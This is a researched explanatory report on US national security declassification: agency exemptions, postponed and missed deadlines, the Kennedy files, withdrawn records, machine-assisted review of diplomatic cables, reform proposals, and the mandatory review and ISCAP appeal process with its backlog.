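ISOO publishes a list of the exemptions that each agency may use. The current list, Notice 2026-04 of 3 August 2026 (ISOO, 2026), covers 32 organisations, counting military commands and parts of larger departments separately where they have their own entries. All 32 have at least one exemption at 25 years, and 28 have at least one at 50 years that required the panel's approval. "Extraordinary cases" are therefore common across agencies, even if each exemption is narrow. Only six organisations have any exemptions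 at 75 years: the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Secret Service and the US Mint.

The CIA may use seven of the nine grounds at 25 years, all except advanced weapon technology (25X4) and war plans (25X5). At 50 years it may use the same seven and both special codes. At 75 years it may use three, covering intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, and foreign relations. The September 2019 list gave the CIA all nine grounds at both 25 and 50 years (ISOO 2019), but weapon technology and war plans had been removed by February 2024 (ISOO 2024).

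These permissions also limit referrals, because an agency should receive only information that it is authorised to exempt. If a State Department reviewer finds a CIA passage about advanced weapon technology in a 25-year-old file, the reviewer should not refer it to the CIA on that ground, because the CIA is not authorised to exempt such information. An accurate list of permissions can therefore prevent some pointless reviews.

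Counting exemption codes is a poor way to estimate how many pages remain secret, because a code does not show how much an exemption covers. For example, the Mint's 75-year exemption falls under 25X8, the category for emergency plans and infrastructure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it applies only to security specifications for the bullion depository at Fort Knox.

The notice also gives the approval date of each agency's declassification guide. Agencies must review and update their guides at least every five years, but 23 of the 31 guides on the list were more than five years old when ISOO published it. The CIA's dated from December 2018. Agencies may have reviewed these guides since the panel approved them, but their reviewers are still working from the old versions. This is lawful because an approved guide remains in effect until the panel approves a new one. An agency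 that is slow to revise its guide therefore keeps its existing exemptions and has little reason to hurry. A regime could correct this by making exemptions lapse when the guide is overdue for review.

The newest agency on the list is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which opened in 2005, so its oldest records will start to reach the 25-year deadline in 2030. The panel approved the office's guide in May 2026.

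### A record from March 2001

Suppose a CIA officer wrote a classified memo in March 2001 describing an intelligence method. The memo is a permanent record, contains no other agency's information and is not part of a file block or an exempt series. If the CIA does nothing, the memo loses its classification on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | When the agency can propose an exemption | What it must file | Latest release if the panel approves |
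|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | From the end of 2021 to the end of 2025 | A precise description of the information, the reason under one of the nine grounds, and a date or event for release | 31 December 2051 |
| 31 December 2051 | From the end of 2046 to the end of 2050 | A new justification as an extraordinary case, with a release date or event and a statement of support from the Director of National Intelligence | 31 December 2076 |
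| 31 December 2076 | From the end of 2071 to the end of 2075 | A further justification for the specific information, with a new date or event and another statement of support | The date the panel approves |

If the CIA's 2018 guide covers the method, the agency does not need to file anything new before the 2026 deadline. A reviewer only has to identify the passage and mark the memo "25X1" with the approved release date. If the guide does not cover the method, the CIA had until the end of 2025 to propose an exemption. The years 2051 and 2076 are the latest possible dates at each stage, and the panel may have set earlier ones.

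If the memo also names an informant, that name can stay classified until the end of 2076 without the agency proposing an exemption at 50 years. The rest of the memo may be withheld too, because ISOO's directive encourages agencies to redact exempt passages and release the remainder but does not require this in an automatic review. One sensitive paragraph can therefore keep a long report withheld until someone requests it.

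If a White House official had written the March 2001 memo, it would normally remain classified until 31 December 2034 instead. The records of George W. Bush's presidency are treated as a single block, dated from the end of his presidency in January 2009.

### Declassified records that stay closed

Declassification does not make a record public. According to Bill Leonard, then ISOO's director, hundreds of millions of pages at the FBI alone were declassified on 31 December 2006. He stressed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Automatic Declassification* that this did not mean the pages were disclosed or immediately available.

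Other laws may still require or allow an agency to withhold declassified records. An FBI file on a suspected spy might contain the medical history of a neighbour whom agents interviewed, and privacy law can protect that history long after the investigation has stopped mattering to national security. Under a State Department regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, declassification does not by itself authorise disclosure, and information may remain exempt under the Privacy Act, the Freedom of Information Act or other confidentiality laws.

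The National Security Archive notes that automatically declassified records must also be processed at the National Archives before anyone can read them. The 25-year rule sets no deadline for this work, although the order directs agencies to organise their records, as far as practicable, so that they can release documents when they are declassified.

When an agency reviewing a referred record wants to withhold information for a reason other than national security, it must identify the specific information and the law that applies. That gives archivists a basis for releasing the rest. If records pass the deadline unread, someone must still check them for private information before the public can see them, so automatic declassification may only postpone the review.

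## How automatic deadlines are postponed, missed and reversed

The 25-year rule was due to take effect in April 2000, but presidents postponed it twice, and it first took effect on 31 December 2006. Since then, agencies have formally met the deadline while the records stayed closed, and have withdrawn records that were already open. An overseer could have noticed signs of most of these failures at the time.

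### Moving the first deadline

Clinton's 1995 order gave agencies five years to deal with their permanent classified records from before 1975, more than 1.5 billion pages in all. Clinton expected them to check samples of the older material and release much of it in bulk. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) reports that virtually every agency instead read its files line by line, whatever their age or level of classification. Many agencies also took several years to start. As the deadline approached, most agencies realised they would miss it, and Clinton postponed it in November 1999.

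| Order | Deadline for old records with one agency's information | Deadline for old records with several agencies' information |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1995 | April 2000 | April 2000 |
| Clinton, 1999 | October 2001 | April 2003 |
| Bush, 2003 | 31 December 2006 | 31 December 2009 |
| Obama, 2009 | End of the year in which the record turns 25 | Up to three years after referral |

Bush's order also allowed five extra years for microfilm, film and similar media, and agencies could add the extensions together. So a roll of Army microfilm from 1962 that contained State Department information did not reach its deadline until the end of 2014.

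Some agencies avoided the deadline for much of their material. In 1998 the White House exempted whole file series at ten agencies, nearly 190 million pages. The exemptions covered 94.5 million pages at the CIA, or 60 percent of the records it would otherwise have had to review, but under 4 percent at the State Department. In October 1995 the directors of the FBI and ISOO had signed an agreement that permanently exempted every FBI record, on the ground that release would almost always violate privacy law. After a preliminary review of its old files, the FBI concluded that it did not need a blanket exemption, and by November 2006 it had stopped relying on the agreement. That December it let 270 million pages be declassified automatically without reading them. David knew of no other records that were automatically declassified that month.

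Despite the postponements, the deadline had a large effect. Agencies declassified fewer than 100 million pages in the 14 years under Reagan's order, which set no general deadline. Between 1995 and 2005, they reviewed 1.5 billion pages and declassified about 1.1 billion of them. The deadline made agencies hire reviewers even though the president might postpone it again, partly because no agency could be sure of getting an extension.

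An overseer could have predicted the postponements by comparing the number of pages agencies reviewed each year with the number still to be reviewed. In 1996 ISOO stopped publishing the number reviewed, and it did not resume until 2004, so the public could not make this comparison when either postponement happened. During those years ISOO reported only the number of pages declassified, which can rise every year while agencies fall further behind.

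### What the page counts hide

The published totals may also be unreliable. In *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, David (2013) doubted that all the pages reported as declassified were ready for release. Several agencies may have counted the same document after each had cleared its own part, and some probably counted pages that had never been classified. The Army's totals also differ widely between sources. ISOO's annual reports list 85 million pages declassified by the Army from 1995 to 2005, but the Army's own plan of January 2006 gave 171 million as the number it had declassified or would declassify.

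David also collected figures for individual agencies.

| Agency | Period | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share declassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 1995–2011 | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| National Security Agency | 1995–2006 | 48 million | 38 million | 79% |
| Army | 1995–2011 | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
| Navy | 1995–2011 | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
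| Air Force | 1995–2011 | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
| CIA | 1995–2011 | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Department of Energy | 1995–2011 | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |

The shares in the last column depend on more than an agency's openness. A low share may only mean that an agency's files are sensitive. The Department of Energy, for example, holds nuclear weapons records. A high share may leave out pages that were exempted before review. The National Security Agency had 27.6 million such pages, exempted as file series in 1998, and its share drops to about half if they count as withheld.

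The review method also affects the figures. All the agencies except the CIA judged documents "pass-fail", withholding a whole document if a single word in it still needed protection. This is quicker than blacking out the sensitive words, because reviewers don't have to copy and edit each page. To check whether pass-fail review withholds too much, an overseer could have a sample of the failed documents redacted and measure how much text remains.

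### Waiting after the deadline

A record that passes its deadline joins several more queues, the first of which is for referrals. The Public Interest Declassification Board complained in 2012 that agencies reviewed referred records one after another and were reluctant to share the guides that would let others apply their rules. In January 2007 the National Archives centre that handled these referrals had finished 11 million pages and had another 9 million pending. At least 75 million pages in the Archives' backlog needed referral.

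The Department of Energy may also have to check the record for nuclear information. Reviewers had made the serious error of releasing some in the 1990s, so in 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment, which required a page-by-page review of any file series that an agency could not certify as highly unlikely to contain such information. Agencies apparently certified very few, so nearly every old file had to be reviewed a second time. Archivists then remove the documents that are still classified, leave notices in their place, screen the rest for private information and move the boxes to an open storage area. In 2007, about 450 million pages that agencies had reported as declassified were waiting for these steps at the Archives' main site in College Park, Maryland.

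When Obama created the National Declassification Center in 2009, he told it to clear the College Park backlog, which the centre counted at 361 million pages, by the end of 2013. By the end of 2012 it had sorted all of them but had finished processing only 94 million, of which it released 57 million. It expected to miss the deadline, mainly because of the Kyl-Lott checks. Most of what it had released was low-level material, some of it from the Second World War, and it had released very few of the top Pentagon officials' files from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. A page target rewards a centre for processing the easy boxes first, so an overseer should also ask which of the most requested series have been opened.

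Many old records had not reached the Archives. Agencies agree with the Archives on how long they will keep each group of permanent records, and the CIA and the National Security Agency keep all of theirs for 50 years. The top-secret files of Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, were subject to declassification at the end of 2006, but under the Pentagon's schedule they could not move to the Archives until 2014. The executive orders only encourage agencies to transfer records when they are declassified, and the Archives cannot force them to do so. If records are declassified after 25 years but transferred after 50, the time limit is 50 years for most practical purposes. Of the big agencies, only the CIA is known to have reduced this gap, by putting copies of some younger declassified records on a database at College Park.

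Unscheduled records can wait even longer because they have no deadline, and overseers looking only at missed deadlines would not find them. In 1956 the Navy sent a collection of secret guided-missile records from 1945 to 1951 to a federal storage centre, with instructions to destroy them the following year. Half a century later they were still there, awaiting a new decision on whether to keep them. The same centre held 225 million classified pages that were unappraised or awaiting reappraisal, about 14 percent of its classified holdings.

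A separate law, passed in 1991, requires the State Department to publish each volume of its history of American foreign policy, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, within 30 years of the events it covers. By January 2019 that deadline had passed for all the events of Reagan's presidency, but the department had still not published many of the Reagan volumes. It cannot publish them until other agencies clear the documents, and the series' advisory committee has repeatedly complained of slow reviews, especially at the Defense Department.

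The records of the September 11 attacks show the same weakness in a case that has drawn much public attention. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asked for priority treatment of 17 interview records and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings about al-Qaeda. The commission that investigated the attacks compiled these records and wanted them released as fully as possible. The board can only recommend release, and was still pressing for it when it published *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) on 1 September, ten days before the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

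### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress set a stricter deadline in 1992 for records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The law presumed immediate disclosure and created an independent board of five private citizens, the Assassination Records Review Board, to decide what agencies could withhold. Only the president could overrule the board, and only on executive branch records. Agencies had to release everything in full by 26 October 2017, 25 years after the law was enacted, unless the president certified that disclosure would cause an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations grave enough to outweigh the public interest.

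The board opened most of the collection before it closed in 1998. The remainder took far longer than Congress had intended:

| Date | President | What the president did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | Trump | Released about 2,900 records and gave agencies 180 days to re-examine the rest |
| 26 April 2018 | Trump | Released about 19,000 more, many still with redactions, and postponed the rest to October 2021 |
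| 22 October 2021 | Biden | Postponed the rest to December 2022, citing the pandemic's effect on the review |
| 15 December 2022 | Biden | Released about 13,000 and allowed six more months for a smaller group |
| 30 June 2023 | Biden | Certified further postponement and left later releases to plans written by the agencies |
| 18 March 2025 | Trump | Began releasing the remaining classified material without redactions, after an order of January 2025 |

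In their 2023 plans, the agencies tied release to events, such as the death of a person named in a record. This replaced the fixed deadline with conditions that someone had to keep checking.

The full release came nearly seven and a half years late. That is slightly longer than the delay to Clinton's first deadline, from April 2000 to the end of 2006, which suggests that putting a deadline in a statute does little to make a president keep it. But Clinton and Bush postponed declassification for every old record that agencies had not finished reviewing, while the Kennedy records still in dispute were a small part of a collection of about five million pages. Clinton and Bush also needed only to sign a new order, without showing that any particular record was dangerous. Trump and Biden could not change the date in the Kennedy law and had to certify harm publicly each time they postponed release.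 Each postponement except the last came with a release or was soon followed by one.

Congress had left nobody to test the certifications. The Review Board had closed 19 years before the deadline, so the president relied on advice from the agencies that wanted the records withheld. A statute that kept an independent reviewer in place until the last record was open would have dealt with this better than a stricter standard of harm. The best warning sign was that agencies repeatedly asked for more time on the same records, especially when they cited their workload. By 2021, when the pandemic may have slowed the reviewers, the agencies had already had 29 years to review the records.

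The 2025 release of the Kennedy assassination files also shows the danger of haste. It exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many still alive, because officials released material in bulk that archivists would normally have screened. Deadlines can also miss records, because they apply only to those that someone has identified as covered. In February 2025 the FBI said it had found about 2,400 records that it had not previously recognised as related to the assassination.

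### Open records withdrawn in secret

In 2005 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that documents he had copied years earlier at the National Archives were no longer on the open shelves. He and the National Security Archive made this public in February 2006. Intelligence and defence agencies had been removing records since the late 1990s, and the National Archives had signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force to conceal their part in the removals. Some of the withdrawn documents had already appeared in the State Department's published history.

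The agencies took the records back because reviewers in the 1990s had sometimes missed another agency's information in old files, so those records had reached the public without a decision from the agency entitled to make it. The question was whether the agencies had taken back only what still needed protection.

ISOO's auditors counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records and examined a sample of 1,353. They judged that 64 percent of the sample still met the standard for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. They also found that the CIA had removed unclassified records to disguise which ones it was trying to protect. The 64 percent figure gives the agencies some support, but withdrawing a record that meets the standard may not help. Researchers had already copied some of the documents, and removing a page from an open file can draw attention to it.

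The Archivist of the United States halted the withdrawals and ended the secret agreements. Obama's order later made reclassification harder. An agency head who wants to reclassify a document that has been publicly available at the Archives must notify the Archivist, who suspends public access while ISOO's director decides whether to approve. The agency can appeal the director's decision to the president.

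The Archives' staff knew about the withdrawals, but outsiders found out only because one researcher had kept copies. A public register listing the date of each withdrawal and the agency responsible would reveal a campaign like this without disclosing what the records contain. If even a register entry would be harmful, an outside inspector could hold the full list and publish the totals. An overseer can also check every year that a sample of records once open to the public is still available.

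### Review by machine

Most of these delays occur because people have so many pages to read. By June 2024 the State Department had used machine learning to help review about 450,000 diplomatic cables. Developers trained a model on human reviewers' earlier decisions, then used it to sort new cables into those to release, those to withhold and those it could not classify confidently, which a person needed to review. In a pilot that ended in early 2023, the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers in at least 97 percent of cases.

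At that rate the model and the reviewers would disagree on up to 13,500 of 450,000 cables. How those disagreements divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful releases matters more than the total, because only the refusals can be corrected later. A useful report would give the two error rates separately and describe how serious the wrongful releases were. Agreement with past decisions is also a poor measure of correctness, because a model trained on overcautious decisions will learn to be overcautious. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the 2006 audit rejected about a quarter of the withdrawals it sampled.

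Other agencies are at an earlier stage or have published less. In 2025 the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools it uses to speed up declassification, and a university laboratory described tests of different models on real records. The board's account includes no error rates for any of them. Cables are also an unusually easy case, since they are short, digital and uniform in layout. The Information Security Oversight Office told the president in 2025 that much of the government's information is still on paper. Agencies would have to scan it first.

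A model does not remove the need for referral, but it could shorten the wait if each agency let the others' software apply its declassification guides. A sensible overseer would have people recheck a random sample of the releases and refusals, and would let the model decide a smaller share alone if they found serious errors.

### A levy on secrecy and new powers for the Archives

Lauren Harper's September 2026 proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute deal with money and authority. Every agency would have to publish what it spends each year on classification, including security clearances, secure rooms and classified computer networks. It would also have to spend an amount equal to 10 percent of that total on declassification, which Harper calls a "declassification tax".

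The levy would give declassification its first budget that grows with the secrecy system. Its weak point is the base from which it would be calculated. Harper herself says there are no reliable figures for the system's size or cost, so agencies would calculate their own bills from poor data, with every reason to keep them low. The largest costs may also have little to do with how many documents an agency classifies. A new secure building, for example, would raise the levy even if the people in it classified less. More money could also pay for more line-by-line reading under the same cautious rules, as it did in the late 1990s. Requiring agencies to report finished releases alongside spending would make this easier to see.

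Harper would also double the Archives' budget and let the Archivist and the National Declassification Center declassify other agencies' records in the Archives' custody once the records are 25 years old. An archivist could then open a file without referring it to four agencies and waiting for each in turn. Agencies will object that an archivist may not recognise a clue that identifies an informant or reveals a weapon design. The mistakes of the 1990s give that objection some weight, although the reviewers who made them worked for the agencies. As a compromise, agencies could have a short period to object to a planned release, and the Archives could proceed if none did.

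The new power would not cover records that the agencies still hold. The CIA and the National Security Agency could keep theirs for 50 years before transferring them to the Archives under the schedules that David described, so Congress would also have to require earlier transfers. Harper also wants Congress to write the classification rules, so that they no longer depend on executive orders. The Kennedy records suggest that such a law would need someone still in place to enforce it after the deadline passes.

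### Release at the president's discretion

Presidents can also release secrets much faster than any deadline requires. On 1 July 2026 Trump said he had told Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, "You can declassify whatever you want", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump authorizes 2020 election records release*. Pulte had no national security experience and was expected to hold the post for a month or two. When asked, Trump said the permission covered records of the 2020 election, which he falsely claims he lost through fraud. A White House task force was already gathering intelligence documents about that election and planned to declassify thousands of them, according to an NBC News report cited in The New Republic's *Trump Tells Loyalist Intel Chief to Go on Declassification Rampage*.

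Under Obama's order, the director of national intelligence may declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the head of the agency it came from, but does not need that agency's consent. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* that former officials feared Pulte could expose foreign partners, informants and techniques for breaking into computers.

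The next day House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the release looked like an attempt to support debunked claims about the election. They asked Pulte to show the committee, in full, any election intelligence he was considering for release, and to let career experts explain how disclosure would affect current operations. As members of the opposition party they had their own interest, but both requests would be reasonable whichever party held the White House.

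The documents, released in mid-July, contained new details about how Chinese intelligence collected information on American voters and about disagreements among American analysts, but they did not undercut the established findings on the election, according to *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some of them cast doubt on the president's claims, and one passage described election systems as difficult to manipulate, according to *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (ABC News, 2026). Publishing the documents let readers check the president's account against them, but not against whatever the task force had left in the files.

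An automatic deadline makes this kind of selection harder, because it releases embarrassing and flattering records of the same age together. It also comes too late for a current dispute, since the 25-year rule would not reach records from 2020 until the end of 2045. Some discretion to release records early is therefore useful, and the final opening of the Kennedy files in 2025 depended on it. But the official who chooses the records can also benefit from the choice. Outsiders could judge the selection without waiting 25 years if the official had to publish the search terms and the number of related documents withheld, and give an independent reviewer the whole set.

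Meanwhile, the same office was late with a mandatory release. A federal law requires the intelligence agencies' assessment of foreign threats to each federal election to be published within 60 days of the end of the election cycle. The assessment of the 2024 election was finished in January 2025. In July 2026, when Pulte had permission to declassify anything about 2020, House Intelligence Committee Democrats were still asking for a public version of the 2024 assessment.

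## Requesting a review and appealing a refusal

Automatic declassification does not apply to records less than 25 years old, and agencies can exempt older ones. Anyone can request a mandatory declassification review (MDR) of a particular record, whatever its age, and appeal a refusal, first within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel has released at least part of most documents it has reviewed, but about 1,200 appeals are pending and it decided only 14 in fiscal 2024.

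### Naming the record

Suppose a historian reads a footnote citing a Secret memo about bomber bases that the Air Force sent to the secretary of defence on 4 May 1988. The historian requests an MDR of the memo under Executive Order 13526 by writing to the Air Force office that handles such requests. The agency must publish that office's address.

The footnote is valuable because the Air Force doesn't have to do the historian's research. The eCFR's *Mandatory review for declassification* requires a request to be specific enough for staff to find the record with reasonable effort. Agencies may turn down requests for broad types of information or entire file series. ISOO (2021) recommends giving the author, document type, date and subject, and notes that a citation in a reputable publication is often enough.

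The Air Force could therefore refuse a request for everything it wrote about bomber bases in the 1980s. But a request for a narrow set of documents may be acceptable. *Another Way*, a chapter of an older National Security Archive guide for requesters, gives the example of all classified cables that a particular embassy sent to the State Department on one topic during a limited period.

People without a footnote can look for the titles of documents that are still closed, which presidential libraries and the National Archives often list. Agencies also sometimes reveal titles when they refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to ask for federal records. Unredacted's *FOIA Tip No. 8* (2010) advises requesters to file an MDR request for those documents.

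### Who may ask and what they cannot reach

Any person or organisation can normally request an MDR, but intelligence agencies may refuse requests from foreign governments and from people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents.

The order excludes some information from MDR regardless of who requests it. This includes information produced by the sitting president and vice president, their staff, and bodies that only advise the president. It also includes operational files that Congress has exempted from FOIA searches, such as certain CIA files, and information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit. Former officials can't use an MDR to get around the prepublication review that their secrecy agreements require.

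ISCAP can't rule on Restricted Data either. If the bomber memo also described a nuclear warhead, the panel could review only the rest of it, according to the National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals*.

An agency that has reviewed the same information within the past two years may decline to review it again. It must then tell the requester what it decided last time and how to appeal.

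Once the Air Force finds an eligible memo, it must review the memo line by line. It must black out the sensitive passages and release the rest, unless redaction would clearly distort the document's meaning or value. It must also give a reason for each redaction. This makes an MDR more useful than the pass-fail reviews that agencies have used for automatic declassification.

If the Air Force holds a document that another agency wrote, it normally refers the request to that agency, collects the answer and replies to the historian. A request for a single page can therefore face the same delays as automatic declassification.

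### From the agency to ISCAP

The Air Force has one year to make its first decision. If it refuses, the historian has 60 days to appeal within the agency. The official who hears the appeal should normally decide within 60 working days but may take longer after explaining why. If 180 days pass without a decision, the historian can appeal directly to ISCAP.

The table shows the latest dates if the Air Force receives the request on 1 March 2027 and everyone uses all the time allowed.

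| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The Air Force makes its first decision | 1 March 2028 |
| The historian appeals to the Air Force | 30 April 2028 |
| The Air Force decides the appeal | 27 October 2028 |
| The historian appeals to ISCAP | 26 December 2028 |
| ISCAP decides | No deadline |

So even if nobody misses a deadline, the case can take almost 22 months to reach ISCAP.

The historian can also go directly to ISCAP if the Air Force hasn't made its first decision after a year. Under the eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*, the historian again has 60 days to file. This deadline is easy to miss because it starts when the agency fails to reply, so the requester gets no letter about it. According to *Another Way*, requesters who miss it have to wait for the agency to finish. It is therefore sensible to put the date in a calendar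 when filing the original request.

The appeal must identify the documents and include the earlier correspondence, but it shouldn't contain classified information. ISCAP's staff check that the appeal is valid, then obtain the documents from the agency. They may ask the historian to narrow the request or choose which documents matter most.

### When the Freedom of Information Act is the better route

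A requester has to choose between an MDR and a FOIA request for the same material. If someone files both, the agency must require them to pick one. If they don't, the agency treats the request as a FOIA request, provided FOIA covers the material.

| | MDR | FOIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute |
| Records covered | Classified records | Classified and unclassified records |
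| What the request must describe | A particular document or a narrow range | A document or a broader subject |
| Agency's first deadline | One year | 20 working days |
| Next step after losing the agency appeal | ISCAP | Federal court |
| Presidential records from before Reagan | Covered | Not covered |

FOIA suits a requester who knows the subject but not the documents, or who wants unclassified records as well. It is also the better choice for anyone prepared to sue, because a federal judge, who is independent of the agencies, can review the refusal. A requester who chooses an MDR gives up that option, but ISCAP won't hear an appeal against a FOIA refusal.

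An MDR suits someone who can name a classified document but can't afford a lawsuit, and it is the only way to obtain a classified White House memo from the Nixon administration. ISOO adds that MDRs have historically led to more releases than FOIA requests. That may partly be because people usually request an MDR for a particular document they already know something about.

The speed of either route is hard to predict. *Another Way* advised people to consider an MDR if an agency's FOIA backlog was longer than a year, because they could go to ISCAP as soon as the agency missed its MDR deadline. That advice made sense when ISCAP's queue was short. Someone who needs a document within a few years, and can pay a lawyer, now has good reason to prefer FOIA.

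FOIA's short deadline offers less protection than it seems to. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) recorded 26 instances in 2024 and 2025 in which agencies used letters about the scope of a request to push work back to the requester. In some cases the Department of Energy threatened to close a request unless the Archive replied within three to seven days, and two of these demands came over federal holidays. A historian who files one request and then goes on holiday could have it closed this way. The Archive has its own interest as a frequent requester, and 26 cases from one organisation can't show how common the practice is.

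A requester can also use the two routes in turn, first filing a FOIA request to learn which documents exist and then an MDR request for the important ones that the agency withheld. The agency might cite its recent FOIA review instead of doing another, but it must still explain the right to appeal, so the requester can take the document to ISCAP.

### How ISCAP votes

ISCAP has six regular members, all senior officials. The president's national security adviser, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the Archivist and the secretaries of state and defense each appoint one. The president chooses one of the six members as chair. The CIA can appoint a seventh member, who votes only on the CIA's own information.

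ISOO's staff and liaisons from the member agencies do most of the preparation. The staff compile the documents into briefing books, and the liaisons consult specialists, check what the government has already released and discuss the cases at generally monthly meetings. The members then vote.

The bylaws in ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2003* (2012) require at least five members to be present. A majority of those present must vote for release to overturn an agency's decision, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against release. If six members attend and three vote to release the bomber memo, one votes to withhold it and two abstain, the memo stays classified because release needed four votes. A three-three tie also leaves the agency's decision in place.

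Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, found in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* (2009) that the panel had ordered the release of information in a majority of the documents it reviewed, each time effectively overruling one of its own member agencies. He called the record astonishing. The members all work for the executive branch, and several come from agencies that classify a great deal, so one might expect them to protect one another's secrets.

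The voting rule helps to explain this. An agency that wants to withhold a document has only one vote, and the other members have less reason to defend its past decisions. William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, gives an early example in Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). Defence agencies had refused to release the substance of a 1964 memo to President Lyndon Johnson about who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. In 1998 ISCAP released the memo in full.

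If ISCAP rules for the historian, the secretary of defense has 60 days to ask the president to overrule it, and the memo stays classified until the president decides. Otherwise the panel's decision is final and binds the whole government. The historian can't appeal to the president, and the 2009 executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A requester who loses can start again, but ISCAP won't reconsider the same information for two years.

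### Weighing damage against the public interest

Suppose the 1988 memo shows that the Air Force knew an accident at one of the bases could endanger a nearby town. A reviewer may believe that the public should know this, but that releasing the memo would still damage national security. Under Obama's order, that reviewer can't release the memo on public-interest grounds.

The order presumes that information still meeting the test for classification needs protection. In "some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the damage, but the reviewer must refer that question to the agency head or the senior official responsible for classification. That official has discretion over the decision, and this provision gives courts no basis to review it.

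The order doesn't expressly give ISCAP the same power. The panel has discretion, so members may well consider the value of a document, but its formal task is to decide whether the information should remain classified. A requester is therefore more likely to succeed by showing that the danger has passed, for instance because the base has closed or the government has already published the same facts. Evidence that the agency classified the information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment would also help, since the order forbids classifying for either reason.

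This arrangement leaves the exceptional cases to an official with a conflict of interest. If the memo would embarrass the Air Force, the person weighing the public interest works for the Air Force. The Kennedy assassination law was stricter, allowing secrecy past its deadline only if the president had weighed the harm against the public interest.

### Challenges from inside the government

People can't request a review of a document they don't know exists, because the request must name it. But the order encourages officials who already have a document to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong, even if a different agency classified it. They may also argue that an unclassified document should be classified.

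The official sends a written challenge to someone with authority to classify the information. Under ISOO's *Classification Challenges*, the official only has to ask why the information is classified, or why at a certain level. The agency must track these challenges separately from public requests, so they don't wait in the same queue, and must ensure that nobody punishes the official for the challenge.

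The agency should answer within 60 days or name a date for its reply. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, the official can take the challenge to ISCAP. If the agency refuses, the official can appeal, first within the agency and then to ISCAP, which gives these cases priority.

Very few reach the panel, which received only one in fiscal 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency. ISCAP upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. Precise markings let other employees use the unclassified parts and make later redaction easier.

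Officials may disagree with more classification decisions than the one a year that they appeal. Agencies may settle other challenges internally, and ISOO encourages officials to raise questions informally before filing anything. Some officials may also doubt that a ban on retaliation will protect their careers. An agency could survey its employees anonymously about how often they see information they think is wrongly classified and why they don't challenge it.

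Outsiders can also complain directly to ISOO that an agency has broken the classification rules, though they rarely do. *Challenging classification*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), contrasts this with the more common FOIA and MDR routes and describes how the advocacy group Open the Government filed such a complaint over information about the CIA's interrogation programme. The complaint has to show that the agency broke the rules, because ISOO's director can order declassification only if it did.

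### How long the docket would take to clear

The Information Security Oversight Office reported that ISCAP received 34 MDR appeals in fiscal 2024 and decided 14. ISCAP closed another 44 administratively because they didn't meet the requirements or the requesters withdrew them. About 1,200 appeals were still waiting.

Earlier figures come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

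| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Pages decided | Appeals pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 1,998 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,037 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 465 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | 436 | About 1,200 |

At 14 decisions a year, ISCAP would need about 86 years to decide 1,200 appeals (1,200 ÷ 14), even if nobody filed another. That figure excludes administrative closures, which removed three times as many cases as decisions did. Counting both, 58 appeals left the docket and 34 arrived, a net drop of 24. At that rate, the docket would take 50 years to clear (1,200 ÷ 24).

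The 50-year estimate may be too low. A decline of 24 a year should have brought the total to roughly 1,150 by August 2026, but ISOO still counted more than 1,200 that month. Closures also don't give requesters a ruling on whether the information should be secret. The panel can't count on requesters losing interest, because when its staff asked them around 2019 whether they still wanted their appeals decided, none withdrew.

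To clear its docket in ten years, ISCAP would have to close 120 old cases a year in addition to the 34 new ones that arrive. If 44 cases a year were still closed administratively, it would have to decide the other 110, nearly eight times as many as it decided in fiscal 2024 and more than twice as many as in 2010.

A staff shortage is part of the problem. Agencies across the government reported the equivalent of 539 full-time employees working on FOIA requests for classified material and other records, 97 on MDRs and 23 on declassification for ISCAP. Those 23 help prepare cases that the panel hasn't yet decided, so the 14 decisions don't reflect all their work. During the pandemic, reviewers also lost access to the secure rooms where they had to read the documents, according to LLRX, an online publication on legal research.

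Missing files cause delays that extra panel staff can't fix. LLRX found that ISCAP was still waiting for agencies to send the records for about 400 appeals, 290 of them from before 2018. Requesters can check an appeal's status in a log that ISCAP has published since 2014. Its categories show whether the panel has asked for the material, received it, begun its review or reached a decision, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log* and the 2019 presentation.

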